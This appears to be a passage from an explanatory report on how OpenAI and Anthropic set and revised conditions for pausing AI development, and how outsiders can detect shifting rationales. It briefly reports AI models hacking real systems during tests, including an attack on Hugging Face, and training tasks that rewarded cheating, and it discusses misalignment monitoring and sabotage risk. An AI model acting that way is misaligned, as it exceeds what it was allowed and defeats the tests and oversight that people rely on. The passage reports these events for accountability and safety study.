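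The main difference from 2023 is that the proposal would limit ability instead of the growth of computing power. The earlier limit would have restricted OpenAI's purchases, but this one lets the company keep buying chips, so it is compatible with the prosperity rationale of April 2026.

The statement about never building superintelligence is newer. In 2023 Altman wrote that it was not "possible or desirable" for society to stop developing AGI forever. He was writing about AGI in general, so he has not strictly contradicted himself, but he and Brockman now accept in principle that OpenAI might have to leave part of its program unfinished.

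The proposal revives the fear of an unsafe race that led to the Charter, and it adds a condition to OpenAI's current purposes without withdrawing any of them. It does not replace the promise to stop and assist, which OpenAI made alone and which would have applied whether or not anyone else made one. The new limits need other companies' agreement, so OpenAI could cite a rival's refusal as a reason to carry on.

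Agreement also requires a way to measure ability. Pachocki suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. On December 4 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's scores and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected the measure to lead laboratories to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Such training can make a model much more capable without improving its text prediction, so a company could stay within the limit and still build the kind of system that Altman and Brockman want to delay.

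## 2021 to 2026: Anthropic's case for building what it warns about

Dario Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. They believed advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and saw this as a reason to build it themselves. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy on when it would stop training or releasing models. It dropped the policy's central promise in February 2026, but nine months later it still chose to delay its next model.

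### Four premises

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, retells the founding argument. The danger from AI depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it, he writes, so a careful company could reduce the risk from the whole industry's models as well as its own. Together with Anthropic's earlier statements, his argument has four premises:

1. Other organizations will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic exists.
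2. Researchers need the most capable models to learn how to make such models safe.
3. A careful company at or near the front can draw its competitors into a "race to the top" on safety.
4. It is possible to build powerful AI safely.

Amodei wrote this account late, when critics were attacking the strategy, but the early texts are largely consistent with it. Anthropic argued in a March 2023 statement of its core views that many of the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so they would be hard to study without such systems. It also admitted that the fourth premise might be false. The company wrote that if safety turned out to be essentially unsolvable, its job would be to collect the evidence and warn others.

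The first premise is familiar from the competition argument. The third is more distinctive, and Amodei explains how he thinks it works. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

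In the 2023 statement, Anthropic said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay lasted roughly six months and that the company had been unsure how safe the model was.

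In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, whose largest version beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many standard tests. Some people who had followed the company closely objected that they had understood its leaders to say it would not advance the frontier. Private conversations are hard to check, and Anthropic made no such promise in its 2023 statement. But it did explain there that it began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. People could reasonably infer that the company meant to avoid taking the lead, and its stated reason for releasing models no longer applied once Claude was ahead.

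In November 2026 Amodei acknowledged that the race to the top works better for a leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He thinks Anthropic's record shows that the strategy has worked, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence so that it can race to the top on safety standards, and that it encourages its competitors to join both races. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the higher standards do not justify the extra speed. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company in second place can still influence the others.

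The disagreement is partly about quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose that without Anthropic, the industry would build dangerous AI in ten years, with a 30 percent chance of disaster, and that Anthropic's example lowers that chance to 24 percent. If competition from Anthropic also causes dangerous AI to be built two years sooner, and each lost year of preparation adds 3 percentage points, the risk is back at 30 percent.

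### The 2023 policy as a set of stop conditions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 came closer to a real stop condition than OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival, because it depended on tests of Anthropic's own models. The policy matched levels of ability with sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels or ASLs. For example, Anthropic needed stronger protection against misuse and theft before training or releasing a model that could help people make biological weapons. If the safeguards were not ready in time, it would pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the original "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

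Anthropic described in detail ASL-2 and ASL-3, the levels that covered the models it would build soon. It left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later, so its stop conditions were vaguest for the models it feared most.

A footnote also allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in some circumstances. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, trace how this exception grew. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic could consider loosening its restrictions if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which is far more likely.

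Other revisions made the policy more flexible. The second version replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In a history of the policy on its website, Anthropic (2026) explains that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. It also lists lapses in 2024, including evaluations that finished three days late, and judges that they posed minimal risk. In March 2025 the company decided against a commitment to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below, so it could reach one level before anyone had agreed how to recognize the next.

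The policy did affect the company's conduct. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers. The same month, it narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered protection against theft by any sophisticated insider. Previously they had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that a few employees able to steal a model added little to the danger, compared with the large numbers of users who might get around the filters. The argument is plausible, but the timing invites suspicion because Anthropic changed the standard just as it had to meet it.

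### Version 3.0: what had worked and what had not

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on February 24, 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) compared the policy's results with its original hopes. It said the policy had pushed its staff to develop stronger safeguards and that meeting the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and governments in California, New York and the European Union had begun requiring developers to publish them. This is some of the best evidence for the race to the top, although governments might have acted without Anthropic's example.

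Two other hopes had failed. Anthropic had expected that when a model reached a dangerous ability, the test results would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models came out before such studies finished. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would recognize the danger and help with safeguards that no company could provide alone, but the political climate had turned toward competitiveness and growth.

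The requirements were becoming harder to meet. Anthropic cited a RAND report, which found that security able to stop the most capable intelligence agencies was "currently not possible". The company said it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but removed the stop condition in advance because it would not want to stop if the situation did arise.

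Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, so it already faced the collective action problem. Since then, the hope that thresholds and governments would solve it had faded. Williams and Freund think the problem is real, but argue that Anthropic, by its own logic, should be campaigning harder for regulation.

### What replaced the pause

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to keep the ASL-3 protections, but tougher security against foreign governments is now only a recommendation. It also publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must explain whether the benefits of continuing justify the risks. If the argument relies heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, both the board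 and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve it.

Anthropic still commits to a delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that can compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

| Situation when such a model is close | Does version 3.0 require a delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Yes, until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
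| Strong evidence that every competitor with one can make that case | Yes, until Anthropic matches their level of safety |
| Competitors are close, and at least one is careless or hard to judge | No |

The third situation looks the most likely, because several companies are closely matched and keep much of their work secret. The commitment, like OpenAI's old promise, is weakest when many companies are competing.

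Williams and Freund at first disliked losing the pause commitment because it made the release of unacceptably risky models more likely. They came to view the revision as a whole more favorably, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They argue that keeping the promise would have given the company an incentive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold. They also value the Risk Reports, but note that Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework".

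They acknowledge a complaint that the company let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. The record supports that complaint, since the 2023 exception covered only extreme emergencies and the 2025 summary referred to a public commitment without mentioning competitors.

Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to make a formal case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this point, but said this was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only the much higher one. Anthropic had not ignored the risk, since it had meanwhile published a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but the new policy no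 longer committed it to make the formal case at the point its models were approaching.

### Revisions from April to July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it stated explicitly that it could pause in cases the policy did not cover, and it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. This is a statement of attitude, so nobody can show that Anthropic has broken it.

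The July version also changed the threshold for automated AI research. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. If AI tools made research twice as productive just as a chip shortage halved the pace, overall progress would stay the same and the second test would not be met. The pace would then double as soon as the shortage ended, although Anthropic reasons that such a steady trend would probably continue without accelerating.

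### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. OpenAI's models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary.

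Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower pause, which covered the higher-risk reinforcement learning exercises during those weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August. In April, before the incidents, the company had frozen all changes to its training exercises for about a month. Staff found problems in more than 10 percent of the exercises, such as tasks that rewarded cheating.

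Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that such pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. One reason he gave was that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that a more capable group of models that behaved as badly as those in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The first reason sounds like the acceleration that Anthropic's research threshold was meant to catch, though "drastically faster" may mean less than twice as fast.

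Amodei said that slowing down had made little sense when people proposed it in 2023. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying those models to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

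This applies the second premise coherently. If useful safety research requires capable models, time is worth more once those models exist. But it is a weaker argument against slowing down in 2023, because time has uses besides safety research. Amodei says a slowdown now would give the public more time to deliberate, and in February Anthropic had complained that governments were moving too slowly. An earlier slowdown might have helped with both.

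If current models still give researchers so much to study, the second premise also gives Anthropic less reason to build stronger ones soon. A defender can answer that stronger models will fail in new ways, and that researchers will need to study those failures before less careful developers build equally strong models. That answer depends on the first premise, that others will build them anyway.

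Amodei proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, coordinating limits among companies in democracies, and then seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to letting in outside evaluators. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

### The delay of November 2026

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first, very expensive stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Anthropic delayed it to better protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces a passage in which Amodei said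 that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Some press reports confused this with a separate decision about releases. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model during testing. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

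Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median estimates:

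| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By the same modeling, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and its researchers can use the time to find better ways of training the model. The delay could still be worthwhile if it makes the weights harder to steal, which the estimate does not measure.

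### What would make Anthropic stop?

Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He adds in parentheses, apparently about safety, that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

This is a promise to stop if the fourth premise fails, but it doesn't specify what evidence would show that it had failed. The company's tests may not provide that evidence in time. In its later assessment of the summer's incidents, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Amodei also said the training delay would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic would make that judgment itself, but he also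 wants a law that would let the government block training or release, which would take the judgment away from the company.

The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei about how long the safety work will take. Lifland argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an agreement with China. Amodei's plan could succeed with little Chinese cooperation if a year or two of work on current models is enough, but it is inadequate if the work takes ten years.

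### Open updating, or a new reason each time?

Anthropic has been more open about changing its mind than most of the organizations described so far. It published its old policies alongside the new ones, listed the hopes that had failed and explained why it was dropping the pause. Amodei publicly changed his position on slowing down. Moving staff and withholding models also costs money, though investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, which began trading on November 19, rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement.

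A skeptic can point out that Anthropic's arguments, though each plausible by itself, have all left it building more capable models. Anthropic had hoped to use thresholds to persuade the world to act, and when that failed, it concluded that it should not be bound to pause alone. It had worried about speeding up the field, but once it took the lead, it argued that leaders have more influence. In 2023 it judged models too weak for a pause to be useful, and once they were strong enough, Amodei still ruled out a pause because of authoritarian states. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, and a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

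Readers on LessWrong disagreed about the November delay in much the same way. One pointed to the staff transfers as a real sacrifice. Another asked whether Anthropic had just finished training one group of models and would use its computers for later stages of training before starting the next. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement alone, because a planned gap and a sacrifice would look the same to them.

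Anthropic announced the February rewrite, gave reasons for it and published its first Risk Report, so the rewrite does not count as rationale drift in the full sense. But the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose its revisions and also decide whether each risk assessment is adequate. From 2023 to February 2026, every change to the pause commitment made it easier for Anthropic to continue. The delays since then break that pattern, which is evidence against the harshest version of the skeptic's account, though they are voluntary and Anthropic can end them at any time.

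## 2016 to 2026: how outsiders can detect a change of reasons early

Readers of Anthropic's announcement could not tell whether its November 2026 delay was a sacrifice or a planned gap. Outsiders face this problem with any program whose managers control most of the evidence. People who watch AI companies have tried comparing official texts, keeping scorecards, counting words and, most recently, putting evaluators inside the companies. Comparing texts takes little effort and shows changes in what a company promises. Evidence from inside the company gives a better picture of what it does, but the company can usually cut off access.

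### Comparing official texts

Willison copied OpenAI's mission statements from its tax returns for 2016 to 2024, which the news organization ProPublica puts online. He loaded them into the software that programmers use to track changes in code, and it marked every word OpenAI had added or removed. Anybody can do this for an organization that publishes a new version of the same document every year.

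An outsider who compared only OpenAI's mission statements would have missed the safety conditions it accepted when it restructured in October 2025. Ebrahim, who noticed that the word "safely" had gone from the mission statement, also lists these conditions. A committee of the foundation's board can act on safety risks, possibly by halting a release. On safety and security questions, the company's own board must consider only the mission, not finances. Ebrahim doubts that the conditions will work well, because all but one of the directors sit on both boards and would largely be overseeing themselves.

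Anthropic is not a nonprofit, so it does not have to file a yearly mission statement with the tax authorities. The nearest equivalent is its certificate of incorporation, which the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the state of Delaware. According to Willison (2026), the 2021 certificate commits the company to developing AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions use the phrase "for the long term benefit of humanity". Almost nothing Anthropic could do would clearly contradict either phrase. A company can therefore avoid detection by this method if it chooses a purpose so broad that it never has to change the wording.

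Safety policies are more specific, and some companies publish a *redline*, a copy that shows what each revision deleted and inserted. In late May 2026, Anthropic's policy page offered redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause. The omission may be innocent, because a redline of a complete rewrite would be mostly crossed-out text and Anthropic explained its reasons in a separate post. A list of every old commitment, marked as kept, weakened or dropped, would have served readers better. Outsiders can make this list themselves if they saved the old version.

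### Scorecards and lists

Independent trackers try to do this work for readers. Stein-Perlman started one, AI Lab Watch, in 2024. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked whether companies that had signed safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024 published their policies by the February 2025 deadline. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, graded companies in December 2024 and twice in 2025. A check against a deadline ends when the deadline passes, and a scorecard run by one person stops when that person loses interest. Readers who don't check the date of the last entry may mistake an abandoned tracker for evidence that a company has changed nothing.

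Lists of a company's conduct have a different weakness, which is that critics and the company can each compile one to support their own view. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces nine items that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin held against Anthropic in October. They include deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on accelerating AI research, the rewritten safety policy and a draft federal bill that would override parts of state law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with his own list of sacrifices for safety, such as supporting a California safety law, filtering dangerous biology questions and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He called the first four of Calvin's items ordinary business and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three better.

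Both lists may be accurate, but each man picked his items after the events, so neither list can show which way the company is moving on balance. The comparison would be fairer if someone had written down in 2023 which actions would count for and against Anthropic's founding argument, and then recorded every such action.

### Counting words in 454 documents

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) made the most systematic attempt so far to track one developer's language in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*. They collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 of its publications, dated from December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words, such as "safe", "safety" and "safely", into 75 concepts and counted each concept by year. Then they used software to group two- and three-word phrases with similar meanings, and labeled the groups by hand. Finally, they read the articles that used a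 form of "ethics" or carried a safety tag, and recorded where the word appeared and what purpose it served.

The study gives these yearly counts for the website articles:

| Year | Safe | Risk | Policy | Alignment | Responsible | Trustworthy | Governance | Benefit humanity | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2016 | 13 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
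| 2017 | 16 | 0 | 143 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 30 | 11 | 83 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2019 | 121 | 19 | 27 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2021 | 24 | 12 | 11 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2022 | 64 | 45 | 20 | 57 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 384 | 203 | 92 | 37 | 50 | 32 | 33 | 18 | 1 |
| 2024 | 687 | 386 | 122 | 40 | 28 | 51 | 18 | 18 | 7 |
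| 2025, to July | 322 | 199 | 57 | 18 | 37 | 24 | 5 | 10 | 3 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles used any form of "ethics", usually in passing. The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer and included the word only because it was in his old job title. Academic writing used it more, in 31 of 180 publications. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a narrower language of safety, risk and compliance, and they call this ethics-washing. The counts support the conclusion about language, but they cannot support the charge of ethics-washing, because how often a company uses the word doesn't show how well it treats people.

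The counts also seem at odds with OpenAI's mission statement. Mentions of "safe" and its variants rose from 24 in 2021 to 687 in 2024, but OpenAI's tax return for 2024 dropped "safely" from the mission. An outsider who looked at only one of these sources could conclude either that OpenAI cared far more about safety than before or that it had stopped caring.

Part of the increase comes from OpenAI publishing more text. The 2024 count of "safe" is about 29 times the 2021 count, so the word became more frequent only if OpenAI published less than 29 times as much text. For example, if it published 20,000 words in 2021 and 500,000 in 2024 (invented totals, since the study gives none), the rate would have risen only from 12 to about 14 mentions per 10,000 words.

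As a rough check, total mentions of the other eight terms in the table rose from 38 to 670, or about 18-fold, so "safe" grew about 1.6 times as fast. Most of the increase in "safe" was therefore shared by the other terms. OpenAI may simply have been publishing more, or it may have been writing more about this entire subject. We would need the total number of words to tell which. The 2025 column covers only seven months, and at the same pace the full year would have had about 550 mentions of "safe".

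Raw counts also miss changes of meaning. "Policy" appears 143 times in 2017, when it usually meant the rule by which a reinforcement learning model chooses its next action. By 2023 it mostly referred to rules for using OpenAI's products and proposals for regulation. Much of the 2019 jump in "safe" came from Safety Gym, which is research software. The counts for "ethics" add up to 16, but the hand audit found at least 21 mentions, with one in each of 11 articles and two or three in each of five others.

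Anyone repeating the exercise should divide by total words, compare similar kinds of documents (a technical report on a model's dangers will use "risk" on every page), and read a sample of the uses. Where a word appears matters more than how often, because one "safely" in an organization's statement of purpose can bind its directors, while 687 mentions in blog posts do not. A company can also easily inflate a word count by writing more. A promise that contains a number is harder to get around. In July 2023, for example, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence, and it dissolved the team responsible less than a year later.

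Websites also change without notice. Wilfley and colleagues found from archived copies that OpenAI had changed the label on Altman's essay "Planning for AGI and beyond" from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety". That edit is trivial, but researchers who collect old articles from a live website will treat any rewritten ones as originals.

### A procedure for outsiders

The following steps come from the cases described so far. They are not an established method, and nobody has tested them on other programs.

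1. Collect the documents in which the founders explained why the program was worth its risks, and save dated copies.
2. Split the explanation into premises that could turn out false.
3. For each premise, write down an observation that would count against it, with a number and a date where possible. Do this before looking at the latest news.
4. Note who holds which rationale. The staff, the officials who pay and the people exposed to the risk may have agreed to the program for different reasons.
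5. Date the lapse of each premise, and date the first appearance of any replacement rationale.
6. Ask the organization what would now make it stop.

The fifth step distinguishes a backup reason from an improvised one. A second reason that officials were already giving while the first still held deserves more trust than one that appeared in the month the first collapsed. The sixth step is useful even when the answer is disappointing, because an organization that has honestly changed its mind can usually say what would change it again.

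Applied to three of the historical cases, the procedure finds these signs:

| Case | Sign | Who could see it | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Papers at Strasbourg show no German bomb, November 1944 | Groves, the Alsos team and a few scientists | Nine months before Hiroshima |
| Atomic bomb | Germany surrenders, May 1945 | Everyone, but few knew the project existed | Three months before Hiroshima |
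| Shuttle | NASA postpones its space stations, by 1971 | Anyone who followed NASA's budget | Ten years before the first flight |
| Shuttle | NASA aims for 24 flights a year when the economic case needs about 30 | Anyone who compared the two figures | Before the Challenger accident |
| Polio foundation | Its president worries about becoming obsolete, 1951 | His friends and colleagues | Seven years before the new mission |
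| Polio foundation | The vaccine works, April 1955 | Everyone | Three years before the new mission |

### Late 1944: good signs that almost nobody could see

A cleared official could have run the whole procedure in December 1944. Bush's March 1942 memo contained both rationales. A sensible test of the German rationale would have been whether Germany had a uranium separation plant or a working reactor, and the Strasbourg papers mostly answered that. The official would also have found that the Pacific rationale dated from before the lapse, which is in its favor, but that many scientists did not share it. That should have led the official to the sixth step, and to ask whether a Japanese offer to negotiate would stop the work, which nobody seems to have asked.

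An outsider could not have used the procedure on the Manhattan Project, because its founding documents were secret. Senator Truman noticed the cost but got no explanation, and Rotblat had agreed to hide why he left. For a program this secret, the procedure is useful only to insiders or to a legislature that has appointed someone with the clearance to carry it out.

### 1971: the Shuttle announces its own test

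The Shuttle is the best case for the procedure because its founding documents were public, and so was the loss of the space stations it was meant to serve. Somebody applying the second step in 1971 would have noticed that the Shuttle's supporters had changed their justification from serving stations to launching satellites cheaply. NASA could have replied that it had only postponed the stations, and it did eventually build one. So in 1971 the procedure would have justified asking NASA about the change, but not yet accusing it of wrongdoing.

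An outsider could have written down Mathematica's break-even flight rate in 1972 and compared it with the actual number of flights every January. The shortfall had undermined the replacement rationale before the first accident, and anyone with a list of launches could have seen this.

Picking the right forecast to track is easy in hindsight, though. The study contained dozens, and a critic in 1972 might have followed the development cost, which would have revealed much less. The procedure also would not have revealed the danger from the rubber seals whose failure destroyed Challenger. It tests whether a program still has a good reason to take a risk, while engineers have to judge how large the risk is.

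### The March of Dimes: a false alarm?

On paper, the polio foundation should seriously worry outsiders, because its leaders began looking for a new purpose that suited their fundraising before the old one had lapsed. A weapons laboratory that did the same would deserve an investigation.

But the foundation changed its goal openly, put few strangers at risk and could not stop unhappy donors from leaving. If the procedure is meant to find programs that impose unjustified risks on strangers, this was mostly a false alarm. The foundation did, however, break its promise to keep paying for polio patients' care. The fourth step would have identified those patients as people who depended on the old rationale and had little say in the new one.

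The case suggests that outsiders should first ask who is exposed and whether those people can leave, but false alarms will still be common if hidden changes of purpose are rare. Suppose 5 programs in 100 have lost their rationale without admitting it, and the procedure flags 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the others. It will flag 4 programs correctly and 19 wrongly, so a flag will be right about one time in six. That is enough to justify asking for a stop condition, but far too weak a basis for closing a program.

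### Resignations and dismissals

Employees often know that a program's reasons have changed years before any document shows it. Resignations are the most visible sign, but large companies lose staff all the time. A resignation is therefore useful evidence mainly when the person gives a reason that others can check, such as Turner's complaint that Google had deleted its list of forbidden uses. Complaints that the culture has got worse are usually harder to check.

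Companies can easily discourage departing employees from warning outsiders. Until May 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Resignations also weaken later warnings, because the people most likely to object have left.

A dismissal is harder to interpret, as a case at OpenAI shows. On October 8, 2026, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on safety at the company, published a letter about their removal. OpenAI replied the next day in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said it had "parted ways" with the three the previous week, after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information.

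*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate its models' attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, but gave no further details.

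Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know, and a company can enforce the rule sincerely or selectively. Outsiders cannot decide between the accounts without seeing the messages and the policy. But they can check whether OpenAI keeps its promise to admit outside safety monitors, as the researchers urged it to do. METR could also report how many OpenAI employees agree to speak to it in the next investigation. If the number falls sharply, the dismissals have frightened people, whatever OpenAI intended.

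### What the law protects

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also give them a way to report anonymously inside the company.

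This law covers a change of reasons poorly, because an employee who notices that managers have stopped believing the founding argument has not yet seen a specific danger. The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so employees could report a breach, but a company can avoid one by revising the framework first. The law also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or private evaluators such as METR.

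Company policies can fill some of the gaps. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy against retaliation, which added ways to report breaches of its safety policy and let employees who are unsure ask informally whether something might be a breach. But because this is Anthropic's own policy, the company can change it.

### Evaluators inside the company

The newest method is to place outside evaluators among a company's staff. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026, comparing it to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The company says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they are judging. The six evaluators can publish without a company veto, as Boero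 (2026) emphasized in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, as EconoTimes emphasized in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR wrote its October 20 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), under an earlier and weaker arrangement. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and Anthropic had the right to block the review, though it removed nothing. The August report, *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026), splits its case into eight numbered claims, for example that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. This is close to the second step of the procedure, and it lets a critic say which part of the argument is weak.

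Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low in July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than readers could tell from public evidence.

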